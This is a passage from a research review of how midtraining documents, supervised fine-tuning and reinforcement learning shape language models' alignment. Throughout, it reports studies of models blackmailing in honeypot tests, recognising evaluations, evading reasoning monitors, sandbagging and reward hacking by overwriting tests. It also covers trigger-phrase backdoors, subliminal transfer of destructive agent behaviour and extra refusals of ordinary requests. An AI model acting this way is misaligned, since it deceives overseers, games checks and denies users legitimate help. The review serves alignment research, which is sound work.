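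None of these examples contradicted the missing rules, because the solutions never needed them. But a model trained on a thousand solutions without a capitalised AND can reasonably learn that Python 4 programmers don't write one. Leaving a rule out of the examples can therefore weaken it, and a lab whose chats rarely touch on some part of its constitution could be doing this without meaning to.

### Later training on other subjects

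Most post-training isn't about the model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether a value would survive such training. They chose compassion towards animals partly because ordinary alignment training rarely mentions it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see.

The researchers generated about 2,500 documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. The documents present animal welfare as something successful organisations take into account, and state that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for other species. None contains an instruction to care about animals. The researchers trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these documents, and another on chats in which the assistant answers questions about animals compassionately. They then trained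 both copies further on ordinary chats that had nothing to do with animals.

Their test, ANIMA, has 26 questions about situations such as farming, wildlife management and unfamiliar species. A language model judges whether each answer passes on criteria such as offering a less harmful alternative. The average scores were:

| Further training | Animal documents | Animal chats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
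| 2,500 ordinary chats | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 ordinary chats | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on documents had lost its large lead after 5,000 post-training chats, a tiny number by commercial standards. The comparison was uneven from the start, because SFT trains only on the assistant's words. The document copy therefore trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the SFT copy on 0.19 million. Both copies' scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 chats, although those chats weren't about animals, so the gap closed partly because the SFT copy caught up. Some of the rise may reflect the models getting better at answering questions.

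There was some evidence that the value spread. A model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, against 44.8% for a model trained on documents about urban density. It also showed more compassion towards people, whom the animal documents never mentioned, and this difference was still significant after further chats. There is reason for some caution about these scores, because the same small Gemini model wrote the documents and judged the answers. Documents written by Grok and Claude models led to scores 8 to 9 points lower. The researchers attributed this to the quality of the data, but it could also happen if the judge favoured its own style.

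In a plain-language summary, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) conclude that the effect survives later fine-tuning "partly", and that labs would probably need some way to preserve it. One possibility is to change the kind of later training, since in another of their experiments ordinary SFT greatly reduced compassion, while RL that rewarded generally helpful answers did not.

In the trading world, training on charter documents had a smaller effect when followed by RL than by SFT. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason reliably, so they trained a Gemma 4 base model on the charter documents, recorded how its parameters changed, and added those changes to the released chat version. They then trained the resulting model on the assignments in which the charter and profit agree. With SFT on examples, it followed the charter clearly more often than the control. The main text gives the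 gain as 34%, though the full results show 40% against 20%. With RL on the same assignments and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8%, and all the models came to prefer profit by a small majority.

When the model could reason before answering, RL reduced the effect of the documents only slightly. Its reasoning often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but the model then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers aren't sure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, it had kept at least some of the knowledge but stopped acting on it, which fits the quiz results after the contradictory examples.

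The two studies may have reached different results about RL because they used very different rewards. In the trading task, choosing a crew by price earned the maximum score, and comparing prices is probably easier than applying the charter's seven rules in order. RL would then push the model towards the simpler policy, even though following the charter earned the same score. A general helpfulness score gives a model no such reason to stop caring about animals. Neither study tested this explanation.

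### Why the results differ

The table sets these experiments beside Anthropic's, which gave the most favourable result.

| Study | Model | Subject of the documents | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RL experiment | Haiku-class Claude | Claude's constitution, good AIs | Chats, then RL for harmlessness | Advantage lasted |
| OpenAI | Size of o4-mini | AIs facing dilemmas | SFT and RL on reasoning, no safety training | Lasted near the documents, little sign in agentic tests |
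| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's traits | Ordinary chats and trait chats | Helped on most of four unfamiliar tests |
| Baines and colleagues | Up to 110 billion parameters | A fictional charter | Chats, then task examples or RL | Strong with neutral examples, weak with 2% against |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion parameters | Animal welfare and AI | Ordinary chats | Lead gone after 5,000 chats |

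The amount of text is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least for the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic more than halved its model's blackmail rate with a similar quantity. Going from 190 million to a billion tokens made almost no difference to the 110-billion-parameter model in the trading world, although smaller amounts did make a difference to smaller models. *Alignment Pretraining* measured the base model repeatedly during midtraining and found that its misalignment rate usually reached its final level fairly early. More tokens help up to a point, and both labs were probably past it, but this is an inference from other people's models because OpenAI didn't vary the quantity.

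The content of the documents is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's described a variety of fictional AIs, whereas Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about their own assistant, what it values and why. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested part of this difference and found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants raised their model's score more than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. The trading experiments also showed that worked cases matter. In OpenAI's comparison, changing the AI's choice from good to bad had little effect in situations unlike those in the documents, but both versions used the same style of document. No one has trained one copy of a base model on OpenAI's documents and another on Anthropic's, given both the same post-training and compared them.

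OpenAI's recipe was also unusual in using only synthetic documents at this stage. Baines and colleagues mixed synthetic documents with ordinary pretraining text, as did Cho and colleagues in their constitution study. None of these groups tried both approaches.

Later training clearly matters. Baines and colleagues tested this most directly and found that the same documents produced a charter-following model or a profit-seeking one depending on 2% of the later training examples. Most studies that report lasting gains also followed the documents with training towards the same behaviour, such as Anthropic's RL for harmlessness. OpenAI says safety training could either reinforce the documents' effects or interfere with them. It didn't run a version with safety training, so the most obvious difference between its experiment and a commercial pipeline is still untested.

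One result in the study by Cho and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. The blackmail advantage from constitution documents survived almost undiminished through general SFT and then training on school maths problems. So later training doesn't have to match the documents for the effect to last. The effect may last as long as later training doesn't make an easier policy available to the model, but this is a guess.

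The best-supported explanation is how much the test differs from the documents. OpenAI varied this difference within one experiment, and the gap between good and bad examples was clearest on the questions that came with the documents, unreliable in chats and absent from the average across agentic tests. The results for charter rules without examples also support this explanation. It can't explain everything, because Anthropic's stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail even though they weren't about it.

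Anthropic and OpenAI agree most about blackmail. Both found that training on documents about AI reduced it, and OpenAI found that good examples reduced it more than bad ones. They disagree mainly about how far the improvement extends beyond the blackmail scenario. Anthropic tested this with two other honeypots and an automated audit, while OpenAI measured conduct in real ChatGPT conversations and on coding tasks with opportunities to cheat. Neither company has run all of the other's tests.

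Some of the improvement on blackmail may also come from the model recognising the test. OpenAI raises the possibility that documents about AI safety make a model more aware that it is being evaluated, rather than better behaved. This would explain why bad examples helped, since a story about an AI that sabotages its overseers shows what a safety test looks like just as well as a story about one that doesn't. The explanation fits the other results only loosely. The substantial gains over the untreated model came on two staged tests and not on the test built from real conversations, but OpenAI's other staged tests showed no substantial gain either.

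None of the four groups tested this explanation. The closest evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who found that constitution documents briefly made a model's behaviour depend less on being told it was monitored. This doesn't show whether the model notices a test by itself. Google DeepMind checked its audits for realism, to make them harder to recognise as tests, but didn't compare how often models suspected a test before and after midtraining. OpenAI had its models reason before every answer, so it could look for such suspicions in its existing transcripts.

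## Supervised fine-tuning: reasons, examples and inherited traits

Baines and colleagues undid most of the effect of training on a billion tokens of documents by training on 164 short examples, so a lab that uses midtraining still has to choose its examples carefully. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues turned to documents about the constitution only after training on a small set of example conversations had almost eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct in honeypot tests. They mostly used SFT for these experiments because it is quick to repeat, and they say the same prompts have had similar effects in RL.

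### Examples of resisting temptation

The researchers first tried training on data similar to the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A language model removed the transcripts in which the assistant took the unethical option. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, some 30 million tokens. Its misalignment rate, averaged over the three honeypot scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used as a grader in RLHF worked even worse. The researchers believe that this grader, like Claude at the time, had not learned well how an assistant should behave in such situations.

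The small effect surprised the researchers, since every transcript showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test. The transcripts probably contained little that was new to the model. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of test runs, and the answers in the transcripts came from its ordinary behaviour. Training on text that a model already finds likely barely changes its parameters, because the loss on that text, −log p, is already small.

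Next, the researchers generated the answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They deleted it before training so that the model would learn to answer that way without it. They tried several instructions, including ones about honesty, transparency and deference to humans. The best one combined most of these themes, telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on these answers cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and expanding the set from 29 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

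The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but the rest of its answers differed. In one transcript without the added instruction, an assistant that inspects fishing boats for damage could sabotage a competitor whose hasty checks miss safety problems. It rules out sabotage but spends most of its answer on which system is safer. In one with the instruction, an assistant judged by an unfair performance measure could alter the data. It calls this falsification, then plans to document the situation and object through proper channels. The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning, so these explanations were in the visible answer.

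Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. But the instruction may also have changed the actions, for example by making the assistant raise an objection where it would otherwise have carried on with its task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the actions.

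The conclusion also fits poorly with the document studies by Cho and colleagues and by Khursheed and colleagues, in which adding reasons made little lasting difference. Perhaps a model learns more from giving reasons in its own answers than from reading them in an article about an AI.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. In this case they put the instruction in front of well-behaved answers during training, and report that it reduced misalignment by more. A model trained this way has to learn to behave well despite its instructions, which is harder than behaving well when nothing encourages it to misbehave.

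### Advice on someone else's dilemma

The researchers then wrote a dataset that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" set, the user faces the ethical dilemma, and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing to gain, only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant replies thoughtfully and in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as the 85 million tokens of honeypots.

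They made the dataset in six steps:

1. They broke the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. Claude invented scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, removing common giveaways such as users who introduce themselves by name or explain far more than a real person would.
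5. Claude answered the prompt, with a temporary instruction encouraging it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

In one example, which the researchers picked at random, a security architect works for a power grid where staff must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of the network's capacity. The utility adopted this rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay it causes. The architect asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number, on the grounds that the utility's operations staff, its leadership and perhaps its regulators should decide. It then asks why the earlier failure happened, suggests different rules for reversible and irreversible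 actions, and asks whether approval could be faster.

Nobody in this conversation threatens to shut down an AI, but it is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, which is close to the issue in the blackmail test. The overlap arose because the researchers started the pipeline by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asking which principles in the constitution were relevant. The advice set therefore differed from the test more in form than in subject.

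With step 4 removed, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's 1%. With step 6, the final rewrite, removed, it was 19%, barely better than the 22% for a model with no extra training. The advice format alone therefore achieved very little, and nearly all the benefit depended on the final rewrite.

Google DeepMind's researchers came to a similar view when they wrote trait chats for Gemini. They advise developers on a budget to save the most expensive model for the critique and rewrite, because even a bad first answer, once criticised and completely rewritten, can be better than a single attempt by the same model. They suggest that criticising an answer may be easier than writing one.

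*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a possible drawback of training a model on another model's writing. Its experiments trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to show concern for animals or a drive for self-preservation, using answers that Claude wrote and either Claude or Qwen then rewrote. Claude's rewrites produced stronger traits, but Qwen's preserved more of the model's ability on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Anthropic may have avoided most of this loss, because Sonnet 4 wrote the data for its own training. Its researchers chose not to use the larger Claude Opus 4 because it was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove.

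### How training on a test weakens it

The honeypot training and the advice set both brought the test score down to about 1%. But on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour, a model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots.

A honeypot score matters because it indicates how a model will behave in untested situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a lab's candidate models have a broad fault that leads them to blackmail someone in 20% of test runs, and that the others never do. The chance that a faulty model gets through 20 runs without blackmail is 0.8^20, or about 1%, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model is sound. Now suppose that the lab trains every candidate on scenarios like the test, and the faulty models then blackmail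 in only 1% of test runs but behave as badly as before elsewhere. The chance that a faulty model gets a clean result is now 0.99^20, or about 82%, and the chance that a model with a clean result is faulty is 45%, barely below the original 50%.

Kutasov and colleagues also call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic honeypots, blackmailed at a rate close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training data. The researchers still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, because the test then covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix.

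The advice set doesn't avoid the problem completely. The researchers compared many versions of their data on the honeypots, and picking the version with the best score also makes the model look a little better than it is. This effect is much milder than that of training on the test scenarios, and the result on the separate audit suggests that the improvement was real.

### How much of Gemini's conduct comes from SFT

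Anthropic's experiments show that SFT can change how a model behaves, but they don't measure how much of a released model's behaviour comes from it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) addresses this question for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The company's interpretability researchers gave the pretrained versions of both models only the usual SFT, then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through RL and any other later training.

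The comparison covered a wide range of behaviour. The tests measured:

- breaking a constraint under pressure to hit a target;
- the wrong choice in written alignment dilemmas, and signs that the model suspected a test;
- refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones;
- cheating on a programming task, where the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it wasn't allowed to edit;
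- various behaviours in replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of the company's free AI Studio service.

The SFT-only models scored very similarly to the released ones, which the researchers had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, and now see SFT as a good place to intervene. They warn against applying these conclusions to other companies' models, or even to future versions of Gemini.

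*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* doesn't report scores for the models before SFT, so its title is stronger than the experiment can support. A reader pointed out in the comments that this leaves open how much SFT contributes compared with pretraining. Another commenter suggested that Google's safety RL may be ineffective, in which case the result is better evidence about Google's RL than about SFT. The tests might also miss the traits that RL affects.

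Other experiments give the second objection some support. In Anthropic's experiments, RL aimed at harmlessness reduced misalignment even in the baseline model. In OpenAI's experiments, RL that rewarded only correct answers improved most of the chat scores. RL can therefore change conduct, but whether it does so in a given model probably depends on what the lab rewards and how much RL it uses.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how the stances of small open models changed during post-training. The researchers saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters throughout post-training, and asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. For each training stage, the researchers tracked how much each stance changed from start to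 end, and what fraction of the stage passed before the stance came close to its highest or lowest point.

SFT changed the models' stances early. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That probability neared its peak after 9% of the training. On Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed but support for immigration rose by 15 points. The researchers think the neutral answers probably arose because the chatbot in WildChat was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

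Later preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed these stances much less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired answers in standard datasets usually express nearly the same values, so the model can learn little about values from them. When they built a dataset whose paired answers differed in their values, preference training could change the model's values. Their result therefore mainly reflects the data that developers normally use at each stage, and a lab could give preference training more influence by changing its data.

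### Three traits that survived filtering

If a trait comes from SFT data, the natural remedy is to find the examples that show it and delete them. Google DeepMind's researchers found that this works surprisingly badly. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026), they investigated three traits that Gemini has after SFT and that other models lack:

- **Negative emotion.** The researchers tell the model again and again that it is wrong, and a second model rates the intensity of its distress from 0 to 10.
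- **Date confusion.** Asked to summarise documents from 2026, Gemini sometimes doubts that the year really is 2026. The score is the share of 800 prompts on which it does so.
- **Blackmail.** This is a modified version of the test from Anthropic's case study.

The researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose SFT data anyone can download. Olmo didn't show the traits after SFT. It probably didn't blackmail anyone because it lacked the ability, since it almost never noticed that blackmail was possible. The researchers wanted to know whether the traits came from Gemini's pretraining, from the prompts in its SFT data, or from the answers.

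They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data, using different answers each time. One set was the answers already in Olmo's data, which two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another set, and two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote one each. A model whose outputs are used as training data is called a teacher, and the model trained on them is called a student.

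Blackmail and date confusion persisted when students were trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely disappeared when they were trained on Olmo's. The results with Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern. Pretraining and the prompts were identical in every run, so the difference must have come from the answers. The students' scores broadly rose and fell with their teachers', though students were less confused about the date and more inclined to blackmail than their teachers were.

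Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, whichever teacher model wrote the answers. Something about Gemini's prompts seems to be involved, though the researchers didn't investigate further. Pretraining may also contribute, since a Gemini base model showed more negative emotion than an Olmo base model when both were trained on Olmo's data.

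### Why changing the teacher worked

To find out which answers mattered, the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers to these and Olmo's to the rest was enough to produce the trait, and the reverse mix was enough to remove it. The same held for blackmail with 540 prompts that led either model to play a role. But when the researchers deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, both traits remained almost unchanged.

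This fits what SFT minimises. Filtering out the 734 date examples removes their −log p terms from the loss but adds none that favour treating dates normally. No remaining term bears directly on dates, so the model extends whatever it learned from the other 9,266 Gemini answers. Swapping in Olmo's answers adds terms that favour normal treatment.

The experiments narrowed down the researchers' seven explanations for why filters fail. The table gives their bearing on blackmail and date confusion.

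| Possible explanation | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| The answers carry hidden signals unrelated to their content | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
| Pretraining taught the model about a character called Gemini that has the trait, and SFT tells the model it is Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
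| The remaining answers imply an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on its pretraining prior | Doesn't explain the difference, because the prompts stayed the same |
| Some prompts cause the trait whatever the answer | Doesn't explain the difference, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait for good | Contradicted, because other teachers' answers removed it |

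The two remaining explanations are hard to tell apart. In one, the model generalises from weak versions of the trait that the filter missed. In the other, the persona account from Marks and colleagues, the model infers from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant would give them. When the researchers randomly replaced a growing share of Olmo's answers with Gemini's, date confusion rose smoothly. They see this as mild evidence for the persona account, but weak versions of the trait scattered through the data would produce the same curve.

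Blackmail was much easier to pass on. Almost every mixture the team tried affected it, including one with Gemini's answers on 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail. This fits Anthropic's idea that a model treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a drama. If they are right, a developer who searched the data for threats and coercion would miss the examples that pass on the blackmail.

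A lab that finds a bad trait in its teacher model needs a replacement that lacks the trait, and the student may then pick up the new teacher's own habits. The results in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* suggest that training on a different model's answers may also make the student somewhat less capable. Replacing only a few hundred answers would limit both problems, but the lab would have to find the right ones, and the Google DeepMind team found its subsets partly by guessing.

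### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The hidden signals in the table refer to subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, wrote only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers picked up the trait, even though the researchers had filtered out references to it and no reader could have found it in the data.

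This is alarming for labs that train models on one another's output, but the effect has been shown only in limited cases. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, the traits were simple and passed between matching models, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. The mechanism is unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. If so, labs that update all of a model's parameters would have less to worry about.

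The same problem arises in a more practical form with agents. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on 1,200 records of tasks carried out by a teacher that preferred destructive actions, after filtering out the destructive ones. Another language model then checked the records and found one that the filter had missed, but removing it didn't reduce the transfer. The students' average score for the unsafe trait rose from 35.5% to 41.8%, though the rise probably means nothing, since one student's score jumped from 8.8% to 27.8% after that single record was removed.

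A teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase passed none of this behaviour on to its students, although it had learned the behaviour less strongly to begin with. A preference for reversible actions did transfer, appearing in 82.7% of trials against 1% for an untrained baseline, but the researchers hadn't filtered out examples of it, so this may be ordinary imitation.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) proposes a way to look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. The teacher writes several datasets on different subjects, and the developer trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each one. In simplified form, the change in the parameters from dataset i is t + dᵢ, where t comes from the teacher's trait and dᵢ from the subject matter. Averaging these changes over many varied datasets largely cancels the dᵢ and leaves something close to t.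 Because the method works on the model's parameters, it can detect a signal that a reader of the data can't see. The teacher and student must share the same base parameters, and the Gemini models in Google DeepMind's study did not.

### What labs teach and what they pass on

Besides advice on ethical dilemmas, labs deliberately use SFT to teach models harmlessness, positive traits such as Gemini's, and how to talk about their own values. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried preference training instead of SFT for Gemini's traits, the results were only sometimes slightly better and the training was harder to keep stable. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) presents these SFT studies as part of a newer programme called Deep Alignment, whose researchers work with the Gemini teams to get their methods into released models.

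Training data can have effects its developers didn't intend. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the chats Google DeepMind used to instil traits contained no tool calls, which sometimes made the model worse at using tools. Mixing in ordinary SFT data helped a lot.

A trait can also move from RL into SFT and from one model to the next. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher when they contained such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins, but the habit also grew in answers given without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to RL spreading the habit beyond the setting in which it was rewarded, and to the reuse of model-written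 answers for SFT, which reinforced it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

Google DeepMind's researchers think this kind of inheritance can be useful, because once a lab has taught one model a good behaviour, perhaps by RL, passing it on to later models through SFT is easier than teaching it again.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It hasn't reported how much the filtering alone helped, which matters given Google DeepMind's results. A verbal habit may be easier to filter than a tendency to blackmail, because the word itself appears in the text. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to reduce mentions of goblins.

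## Reinforcement learning: environments, graders and traits

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward, and RL can teach much worse habits. An RL environment consists of a task, any instructions and tools that come with it, and a grader that scores the model's attempt. Because the model writes its own answers, it can find good or bad behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

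In its basic form, RL changes the probability of an answer in proportion to R − b, where R is the answer's score and b is the average score on that task. If b is 0.2, an answer that scores 1 gets a strong push upwards and one that scores 0 gets a weak push downwards. The update does not depend on how the model earned the score.

In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, the grader marks each solution to a programming problem by calling a function that holds the test cases, and the model can overwrite that function. In earlier experiments of this kind, models changed the expected values in the tests, redefined operators such as "equals", or deleted the tests, all of which can earn full marks without solving the problem.

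As an invented example, suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time, cheating always passes, and each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(0.1 × 0.8), or about 1.08. A model that starts by cheating in 1% of attempts will cheat in about half of them after 57 rounds and in 99% after 115. But RL can't reinforce a cheat the model never tries, so a grader that worked well for one model can fail with a more capable one that notices the loophole.

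A model can learn the wrong lesson even from an accurate grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. This is the same as the cheese problem, except that the model is trained on scores instead of example chats. The paper is about models that learn to seek the reward itself. Such a model would behave well wherever it expected a grader to reward good behaviour, so its test scores would reveal very little.

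OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about how a scenario is graded or overseen over the course of some capabilities-focused RL training. This happened in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI calls this reasoning metagaming. It doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but points out that a model would need it to get around monitoring.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in a December 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, keeps the reward close to the developer's rules by teaching the model those rules and then scoring its answers against them. The model first gets supervised training on examples in which the assistant reasons through the relevant parts of a written safety specification before it answers. The prompts in these examples leave the specification out, so the model has to learn the text well enough to recall it. During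 RL, a grader then scores the model's answers against the same specification.

A model that knows the rule as well as examples of refusals can check an unfamiliar request against that rule. For instance, if a user hides a request for malware inside a short story, the model can reason that the rule covers working malicious code and that the story doesn't change what the code does.

The method's first results are now mainly of historical interest. In its system card for o1, an early reasoning model, OpenAI (2024) claimed state-of-the-art results on some benchmarks for illicit advice, stereotyped answers and known jailbreaks, and attributed them to the model's ability to reason about safety policies. OpenAI made a similar case for o3 and o4-mini in 2025. These results mostly concern what a model will say to a user in a chat, and provide little evidence about how it behaves on long tasks that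 involve tools.

Later evidence is more mixed. Li and colleagues imitated the supervised stage on two open models, which removed most of the harmful behaviour in shutdown scenarios from one model and less than a third from the other. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues stress-tested the method as a way to train against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. OpenAI researchers who built on this work say Schoen and colleagues showed that a model can pursue such goals, for example by underperforming on purpose, while appearing aligned.

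Resistance to jailbreaks has not stayed constant either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the system card for two newer models, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks fell. The larger model also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, since released models go through many kinds of training, but they do show that problems remained after the early gains.

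### Rewarding beneficial traits

RL can also cause emergent misalignment. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models learned to exploit faulty graders, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behaviour can spread in the same way.

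The OpenAI team chose fifteen traits from concerns that recur in writing on alignment. They used seven of these for direct testing:

- truthfulness;
- metacognitive transparency, or explaining one's own thinking;
- corrigibility, or openness to correction;
- downside-aware planning, which avoids needless or irreversible risk;
- awareness of differences in power;
- a trait the team calls "anti-hierarchy governance";
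- fairness by standards that apply to everyone.

A language model wrote the training conversations, each from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. The team steered it towards hard cases in which neither a refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes, a change that would require new firmware. An answer scores higher for favouring the lowest-risk workable option, limiting any firmware update to a few robots at their chargers, planning how to undo it, and stating the remaining risk plainly.

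The team then replaced 5% of a realistic RL data mix with these conversations. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but trained entirely on standard RL data. Neither model had trained on synthetic documents about the target behaviour. On new conversations that tested the traits directly, the model trained on the modified mix scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

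Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 alignment and benefit evaluations that other teams, inside and outside OpenAI, had built for other purposes. They also trained more versions, which compared with the baseline as follows.

| What replaced 5% of the RL data | Tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait conversations in all domains | 53, on many subjects | 44 | 30 | 3 |
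| Health conversations with beneficial-behaviour rewards | 19, outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| The all-domain conversations with a generic helpfulness reward | 10, a representative set | Not reported | 0 | Not reported |

The first model gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across the 53 tests. The second, trained only on health conversations, was used to test whether the effect carries over from one subject to others. On coding problems that can be passed only by cheating, it scored 0.400 against 0.136 for the baseline, where higher means less cheating, though it presumably still cheated a good deal. The transfer also worked in the other direction, as a version trained without any health or science conversations improved on health and mental-health tests.

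The last row shows that the improvement depended on what the grader rewarded, not just on practice with difficult ethical conversations. Trait rewards significantly improved seven of the ten tests, but none improved significantly when the team kept the conversations and rewarded helpfulness and following instructions instead. In OpenAI's earlier experiment with documents, by contrast, good and bad examples had often helped about equally.

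The trait model's gain comes partly from caution. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats it refused 2.7% of the time, against 1.5%, and users would probably notice some of the extra caution. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the questions that both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

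The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use privacy-protected data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait model beat the baseline on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. That implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37, which are purpose-built tests. The improvement therefore extends to realistic conversations, but is about a third as large. The researchers don't rule out that test recognition contributed to it.

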